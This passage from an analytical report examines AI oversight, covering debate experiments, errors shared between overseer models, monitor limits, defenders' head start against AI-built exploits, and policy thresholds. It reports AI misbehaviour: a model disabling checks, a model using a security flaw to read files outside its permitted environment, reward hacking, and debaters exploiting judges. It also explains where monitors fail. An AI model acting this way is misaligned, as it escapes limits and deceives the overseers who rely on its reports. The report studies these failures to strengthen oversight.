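| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 8.5 | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |

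The last two pairs have almost the same gap in solving, but debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of repeating it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic and in 16–31% with one.

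Five pairs are too few to confirm the explanation, as the researchers acknowledge, and a weak judge also has more room to improve. The practical result looks more reliable. In the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique achieved nearly all that reduction. Critics may not need to be strong. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from a smaller model helped a larger one improve its own answers, though poor comments helped less.

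Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges of debates between two copies of Opus 4.5. The human judges chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single adviser argue for one side didn't help.

AI judges started out much more accurate than the human judges. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The human result is encouraging evidence that people can correct a mistaken belief, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss and is too low to justify approving dangerous work.

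Debate may be more useful in training than as a final check. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) provides the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to earn high marks without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

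### Errors that two models share

An overseer is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Accuracy scores don't show how many mistakes two models share, because two models that each get 90% of questions right might fail on exactly the same questions or on completely different ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that both models accept:

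shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. Both accept 5% when the first model accepts every false claim that the second does.

A less accurate overseer can therefore be the safer choice. Suppose the model that needs checking accepts 10% of false claims, and a company can choose between two invented overseers:

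| Overseer | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the other model's errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, similar errors | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Less accurate, different errors | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |

An AI judge's marks are also biased by how similar it is to the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine of their AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, but on multiple-choice versions with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

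*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, partly because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. Judges also underrate more accurate models, so a weak overseer may reject good work as well as approve errors it shares.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable models' mistakes were more alike. If that continues, replacing an overseer with a stronger one will improve safety less than the new overseer's accuracy suggests.

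The evidence that choosing an overseer from another company reduces shared errors is weak. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs from 15 open-weight models, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared errors in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is far more informative than knowing who made the models. Both models in each pair judged the same fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges what another has written.

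Adding overseers helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

### Monitors on current models

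Companies already use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor became better at monitoring a stronger agent when it had more compute for reasoning, and that models are generally easier to monitor when their written reasoning is longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. Two models with the same general score can therefore need monitors of different strength.

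Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that incidents such as disabled checks appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In those cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Monitoring detected no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious actions or long-term deception.

These figures are reassuring about common, visible misbehaviour, but they count only what the monitors caught, so they don't measure how much the monitors miss. A rate of 0.01% could mean that the model rarely misbehaves or that the monitors miss most of its misbehaviour. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a security flaw to read files outside its permitted environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Nothing indicates that Anthropic's own monitors had missed similar behaviour, but the incident is a reason not to rely on them alone.

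More elaborate methods such as debate remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### A small general gap as a rule of thumb

A small gap in general ability is still useful to know about when choosing an overseer. An overseer close in ability to the model it checks can probably do most of the same tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-flash judged well only where it could solve the problems itself. In the chess experiments and the oversight games, larger gaps usually made supervision less successful. General scores are also available the day a model comes out, while testing an overseer properly takes time. A company with ten possible overseers could reasonably start by testing the ones closest in ability to the model they would check.

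Choosing an overseer because it is close to the stronger model in general ability becomes dangerous when this replaces testing the overseer directly. The closest model is often the previous one from the same company, which may share many of the new model's blind spots. In some kinds of work, such as finding a well-hidden flaw, the overseer may be at a disadvantage even when the two models are equally capable. General ability scores also come from tasks where nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

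A direct test is to plant known flaws in realistic work and count how many the overseer misses, separately for each kind of work and each serious kind of flaw. The test needs many flaws, because an overseer that catches all 100 planted flaws could still be missing up to about 3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. People or weaker models usually write the planted flaws, so a stronger model deliberately hiding flaws might make them harder to catch.

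## What real vulnerabilities and patches show about a defender's head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release to everyone. About 143 days later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds working attacks nearly as often as Mythos Preview. The defenders had that time to find and fix flaws in their software and get the patches installed on users' machines.

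### What has to fit inside the head start

A head start is long enough only if all the defenders' work fits inside it:

time to spare = head start − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

If the result is negative, attackers can find the flaw while people are still running the vulnerable version. The calculation applies to one flaw in one product. Defenders work on thousands of flaws at once, so a head start that is too short for many of them can still prevent a lot of attacks.

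The start and end of a defender's head start are both hard to date. For each product, it starts when the people responsible get access to the model or receive a vulnerability report, which may be months after the first companies do. A volunteer whose project nobody scanned had no head start in 2026. The head start ends when attackers have usable access, which can be weeks after the weights are released because attackers also need hardware, somewhere to test their attacks and someone to direct the model. It can also end early if someone steals a closed model or gets past its safeguards.

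### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's Project Glasswing enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, which gives defenders a head start of 143 days.

That end date makes sense only if GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview. The two had similar ExploitBench results, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays a second Anthropic test with 100 tasks based on open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. In a separate trial, a researcher spent less than an hour over a day directing GLM-5.3, which found several unknown flaws in a popular browser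 and built a web page that could read a visitor's files. Late August is a fair end date for the head start in building attacks, even though GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models on broader measures of hacking.

Installation takes up much of the 143 days. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The data cover vulnerabilities disclosed in roughly the two years to February 2026, so organisations may have become faster since.

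Suppose a defender found a flaw on the first day of Glasswing and the developer published a fix 30 days later. At the 107-day median, half of the affected systems would have the fix by day 137, with six days to spare. If the defender found the flaw a month later, the halfway point would come 24 days too late. In both cases, the other half would take longer.

### Counting the fixes

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, with running totals. Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out. VulnCheck reviewed it again two months later in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

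| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 9% | 4% |

The November figure of 4,866 comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By this count, maintainers had fixed about one in 11 reported flaws when GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic had also reported only about one in 11 of its findings by then. Defenders had no head start over GLM-5.3 on flaws that Anthropic found after August.

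The 4% figure understates how much maintainers have repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The dashboard includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report. Those fixes still protect users, so 12% is the better figure here.

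Both percentages also mix old reports with new ones. The number of reported flaws more than doubled between September and November, so many maintainers had received their reports less than two months earlier. That explains some of the fall from 9% to 4%, but not why the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can make to their own products without announcing them. These repairs could be a large part of what the programme achieved. A company that controls both the software and the machines it runs on can also act faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports on one such effort, though a count of internal issues doesn't show how serious they were.

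Some unfixed findings don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Anthropic states that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but Cornelißen points out that this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. The figure also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. In one analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

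Duplicates are harder to interpret. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck treats the rise as another failure. But VulnCheck also says that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that is how the duplicates arose, some of these flaws no longer put users at risk.

The main delay comes after the model finds possible flaws. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It then began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people who often have less time for it. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that developers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This figure comes from a competitor and covers only 15 projects, but it suggests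 that careful reports get more flaws fixed than a larger number of uncertain ones.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported were unpatched in November, two months after the head start ended. The head start was too short for open-source software, and nobody outside the partner companies can tell whether it was long enough for the partners' own products.

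### Fixes that are public but not yet installed

Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, and users stay exposed until they receive the repaired version. This period is called the patch gap.

Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. The Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out. It produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released from 17 September to 26 October. If a Firefox user merely visited the attacker's page, the attack would have read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker.

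Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. In total, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once.

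The result has other limits. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, despite also costing around $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models.

GLM-5.3's six successes out of six can't be compared directly with an earlier result for Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. GLM-5.3 needed only one successful attack per browser version and could choose among the available fixes, while Anthropic counted successes for each patch. Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, so keeping source code secret doesn't close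 the patch gap.

Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking at the time. It still succeeded because an attacker only has to finish before users update, and a public fix makes that easier by narrowing the search for the vulnerability.

Suppose users receive a fix seven days after it becomes public. An attacker whose model needs two days to build an attack then has five days to use it, while an attacker with a much better model that needs two hours has nearly seven. If users take 90 days to update, the two attackers have 88 days and almost 90. The weaker model shortens the attacker's window by less than two days in both cases, so once a model can build the attack, how far it is behind the frontier hardly matters. Delivering the update within one day would stop the slower attacker altogether.

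Finding more flaws with a frontier model can temporarily worsen the patch gap, because each fix that defenders publish gives attackers a clue they can use with a cheaper model. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, but the researchers think even that may be too slow.

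Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about flaws that don't have a fix yet. When it reports a flaw, it gives the developer a deadline to fix it before making it public. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. It will also share full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. By Moody's figures, most organisations won't have installed the patch by then.

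### One six-month lag, two products

Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and agrees on a separate timetable with the vendor. A single lag can't be used for both hard-to-update and easily updated products, as an invented example shows. Defenders get a capability 180 days before attackers do, and they need 60 days to find a given flaw in either product.

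| | Browser | Controller in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | 180 days | 180 days |
| Find the flaw | 60 days | 60 days |
| Write and test the fix | 14 days | 60 days |
| Install it on most machines | 14 days | 300 days |
| Time to spare | 92 days | −240 days |

A browser's developer can send a security update to all users automatically, but the operator of an industrial plant may have to wait for the next planned shutdown to install one, because a faulty update could stop production or injure someone.

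Better AI for the defender doesn't solve the plant's problem. In October, Anthropic started a programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Even if a programme like this cut the time to find the flaw from 60 days to zero, the controller would still get its fix 180 days too late. Its operator would do better to use the head start to disconnect the controller from the internet or put other protections in front of it, since neither has to wait for a shutdown.

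The browser's 92 spare days don't make it safe either, because they apply only to flaws that defenders find early in the head start. Every later fix opens a new patch gap, whose length depends on how quickly the developer ships updates.

### What the exploitation records show

Real attacks are a better test of a defender's head start than experiments, and so far the records of them look less alarming. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026. It attributes most of the increase in published vulnerabilities to AI. Later that month, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* put the total above 100,000 and reported that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

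The number of exploited vulnerabilities can grow even if their share of the total stays the same. At 1.4%, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities. The same share of 2025's total, which was less than half as large, is fewer than 700. So the number of flaws defenders have to treat as urgent may have doubled.

The percentage for 2026 is also likely to rise, because confirmation can take a long time. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, studied 1,656 flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% it was more than a year. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports much shorter times to attack. Of 332 exploited flaws that the company tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026, attackers targeted 36% within a day of publication and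 about 85% within 30 days. In Heaton's data, only about 30% were confirmed as exploited within 30 days.

Part of the difference comes from how each source records attacks. CrowdSec records the first attack on servers that run its software, while the government list depends on someone confirming an attack, perhaps long after it began. CrowdSec's period is also too short to show a delay of several years. CrowdSec's figures are more useful for deciding how fast to install a fix, because the relevant delay is counted from the first attack. Those figures and Moody's median of 87 days together suggest that many organisations leave exploited flaws open for weeks after attacks begin.

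Attackers concentrate on a small group of flaws, so the total number of unfixed flaws is a poor measure of whether a head start succeeded. Defenders could prevent most attacks by fixing the right 2% of flaws, if they could identify those flaws in advance. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends setting priorities by how likely exploitation is, how exposed the system is and how much damage an attack could spread.

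VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, about six would be expected, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in 20. VulnCheck thinks the low number suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start could also explain it, because defenders found these flaws first. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

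Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, were a more public test. Security researchers found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

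The defenders' models found the flaws before attackers were known to be using them, which is how a head start is supposed to work. This doesn't show that the danger was small. Site owners may have updated unusually fast because of the publicity, and blocking visitors has its own downsides. Five days without known attacks is also weak evidence, because about 70% of the flaws in Heaton's data took longer than 30 days to reach confirmed exploitation.

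### Why the records rarely identify a model

None of these records can show how many attacks GLM-5.3 made possible. A vulnerability record describes the flaw, when it became public, and sometimes whether anyone has exploited it, but not which tools the attacker used. Examining the attack seldom reveals whether GLM-5.3 was involved, because a program written with it can look the same as one written by a person or by another model.

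Public reports of AI-assisted crime are uneven evidence because they will tend to feature closed models, even if criminals use open-weight ones more. A closed model's developer may notice someone planning an attack and can check the account's history, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves no such history. Tracing the attackers' machines doesn't help much, since CrowdSec finds that attackers borrow cloud servers and soon discard them.

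Comparing attacks before and after August wouldn't isolate the model's effect. By then, defenders were publishing far more flaws, and other models had also improved. Once those flaws were public, attackers could have exploited many of them without AI.

Moody's notes that nobody has publicly documented a criminal campaign on the scale of the AI incidents that occurred during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. It expects the barriers to such a campaign, mainly computing costs and restricted access to the best models, to be temporary. The lack of documented cases is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against a gradual increase in ordinary crime, because that would be hard to trace to any model.

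Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that gradual change of this kind is the main concern. Saxe thinks no single task, such as writing an attack, holds most criminal groups back, so they would gain more from a private assistant that helps with every stage of a break-in and that no company can watch. If Saxe is right, counts of exploited flaws will miss much of the effect, because an intruder who already has a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

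### Using the delay, or doing without it

AISI estimates that defenders' preparation time was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has shrunk to four to seven months in 2026. It supports the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to improve basic security and use AI for defence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that capabilities will spread whatever governments do, so governments should use the time to make society more resilient instead of trying to stop the spread permanently. An article in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

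How much a head start helps depends on what defenders do with it, and the Glasswing figures suggest that finding flaws is no longer the step that needs the most help. Setting up automatic updates and replacing equipment that can't be updated take longer, but they also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. These measures remain useful when the next model arrives, whereas a list of flaws found by the current model soon goes out of date.

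Nathan Lambert has questioned whether the delay mattered much. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had warned in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the wave of serious flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the early-October view but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

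Lambert is right that the most dramatic predictions haven't come true, and that an attack such as the one on Firefox is only one step towards causing harm. But a month was too short to settle the matter, because exploitation can take a long time to confirm. That month also isn't a fair test of a release in April, because by late August defenders had used Mythos Preview for nearly five months. How much difference those months made depends on the repairs that Glasswing's partners kept private. If the ledger included every repair, the delay would have given defenders time for a few hundred, and Lambert's original claim would look stronger.

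Z.ai and other supporters of open models argue that these models also help defenders, especially those whom Anthropic and OpenAI haven't selected. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. According to an article reposted by traeai, the model could be "a gift" for companies that want a cheaper way to find their own weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's weak safeguards but agree that it can help defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that even GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two outside evaluations of security investigation and flaw-finding, at roughly half the running cost.

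In one real case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, The Next Web reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that claim overstated.

Delangue's point holds best where one repair reaches everyone quickly, as with a browser or a large cloud service. It is weaker for a small manufacturer with no security staff. The company could use GLM-5.3 to find its security flaws for very little money. But someone would still have to check the results, obtain the fixes and stop the machines to install them, while an attacker using the same model would need only one of those flaws.

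## Gap measures in laws and company policies

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can skip outside testing of a new model by showing that it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier, compliant one. Company policies contain similar comparisons with rivals' models or the company's own. When a company's obligations depend on a measured gap, the company benefits from a particular result, so the measure has to withstand pressure that research estimates rarely face.

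### The EU's reference model

The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the test in the chapter's July 2025 text. For each systemic risk, the developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" that it knows well. The new model passes if:

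1. the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm;
2. it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks;
3. no known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

A model that passes needs no independent outside evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

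The second condition is the easiest to satisfy wrongly, because many light-weight benchmarks are saturated. On GPQA Diamond alone, Mythos Preview would have counted as no more capable than GLM-5.2, even though it is much better at hacking. The word "relevant" should prevent this mistake in hacking, where better tests exist, but less so in biology, where good tests are scarce.

A low score also helps the developer, so the developer has little reason to draw out the new model's full ability. The third condition covers only known differences, and a developer who hasn't looked hard may not know of any.

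There is still a good case for the exemption, because without it a company that releases a slightly cheaper version of an assessed model every few months would need a full outside evaluation each time. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code separately exempts developers who can't find one. The test would be safer if it required at least one benchmark on which the reference model scored near the middle of the scale, so that the score could reflect an improvement.

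### When a rival releases first

Company safety frameworks usually start from fixed capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. Several frameworks then let the developer's response depend on what its competitors do.

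If a rival releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its own safeguards in that field. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

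Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote, where the company also promised to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival released an equally capable model, a Meta model could therefore stay below that level without any special clause.

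These clauses are based on marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on one company's product mostly burden its honest customers.

Much depends on what "comparable" means. An open-weight release almost never has safeguards comparable to a closed model's, so in practice whether the clause applies depends only on the capability estimate. GLM-5.3 could be judged comparable or not, depending on the test. It nearly matched Mythos Preview at building working attacks but did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on long attack scenarios. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the first result and ignore the second.

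The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak. If the rival has published its weights, a closed model with a single filter meets it. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The clause would be harder to misuse if it named the task and the kind of attacker, and required evidence that the rival's model gave those attackers about as much help as OpenAI's would. Even then, it would not prevent small steps from adding up over many releases.

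### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Other rules compare a company's new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a company uses twice as much compute as before and its new methods get twice as much out of each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. The first version of the policy, from 2023, suggested tracking effective compute through a model's prediction error on test text, which is closely related to the perplexity measure that OpenAI now proposes.

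Three Anthropic models show why the six-month clause was necessary. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A compute trigger based on that error wouldn't have gone off, but the time limit would have, because the last model was released eight months after the first.

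Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the fourfold multiplier for effective compute. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it explains how that model changes the last report's analysis. Deciding whether a model is "significantly" more capable requires judgement, but outsiders can see whether a report is late, whereas they couldn't see effective compute.

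Anthropic also tracks a capability index that applies Epoch AI's method to internal and external benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, Anthropic began using it in the policy evaluations for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 scored one point above the trend.

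Comparing a model with the trend is a sensible way to notice that progress has sped up. But being on trend is a poor reason to skip tests for a particular danger, because a model can be on trend in general and far above it in hacking. The trend itself is also uncertain, because Anthropic fitted it to only eight models.

Raw compute has held up less well as a measure. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's figures, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, many of them far less, and that some of these advanced the frontier.

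### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in lenient rules for open models, which makes its support for a stricter threshold somewhat more credible.

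Tse and colleagues reason that a closed developer's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk, while a published model has no such controls and more kinds of people can modify it. An open model is therefore more likely to cause harm than a closed model with the same score. They also consider society's resilience, so the threshold could rise as defences improve. They concede that some attackers get past closed models' safeguards.

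They don't say how much lower the threshold should be, and a fixed discount would be hard to set. In an invented example, a closed model counts as dangerous at 60% on a hacking test, and an open-weight model scores 50% as released and 62% after someone trains it further. A regulator could lower the threshold for open models by those 12 points, to 48%, or keep it at 60% and test the retrained version. Either method would identify this model as dangerous.

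Applying a 12-point discount and testing the retrained model would give different results for real models. Wallace and colleagues' worst-case training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so the discount would have been too strict. Z.ai's further training raised the GLM-5 model's ExploitBench score by 30 points between versions, so the same discount would have been far too lenient. Testing the retrained model is more expensive, but it avoids guessing the effect of retraining, and Tse and colleagues also call for it. A regulator who also applied the discount to the retrained model's score would count that effect twice. Some extra margin would still be reasonable, because nobody can monitor how people use the published copies.

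Tse and colleagues also match the amount of scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier:

| Open-weight release | Scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Ahead of closed models | The most intensive testing, outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Level with them | Standard evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified evaluation and self-governance |

This scale saves effort on weak models, but the release of a much better closed model would move today's open-weight models towards the lightest level of scrutiny without making them any safer. GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models at hacking when it was also the most capable hacking model anyone could download. How far it trailed doesn't matter to an attacker who can't get past the closed models' safeguards. Tse and colleagues do recommend comparing each release with existing tools, and that comparison should decide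 the level of scrutiny.

They suggest staged release or controlled access for models in their middle risk zone, and give GLM-5.3 as an example. However, a staged release that ends in full publication leaves the long-term risk unchanged.

### What perplexity measures

The most ambitious proposal would limit how capable models may become. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for basing shared limits partly on perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

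Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often quote its logarithm, here 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

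*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These differences are larger than they look because they compound over many tokens. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a model about 1.26 times as likely to predict each token correctly, on average, and about 100 times as likely to predict a whole 20-token sequence.

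### OpenAI's case

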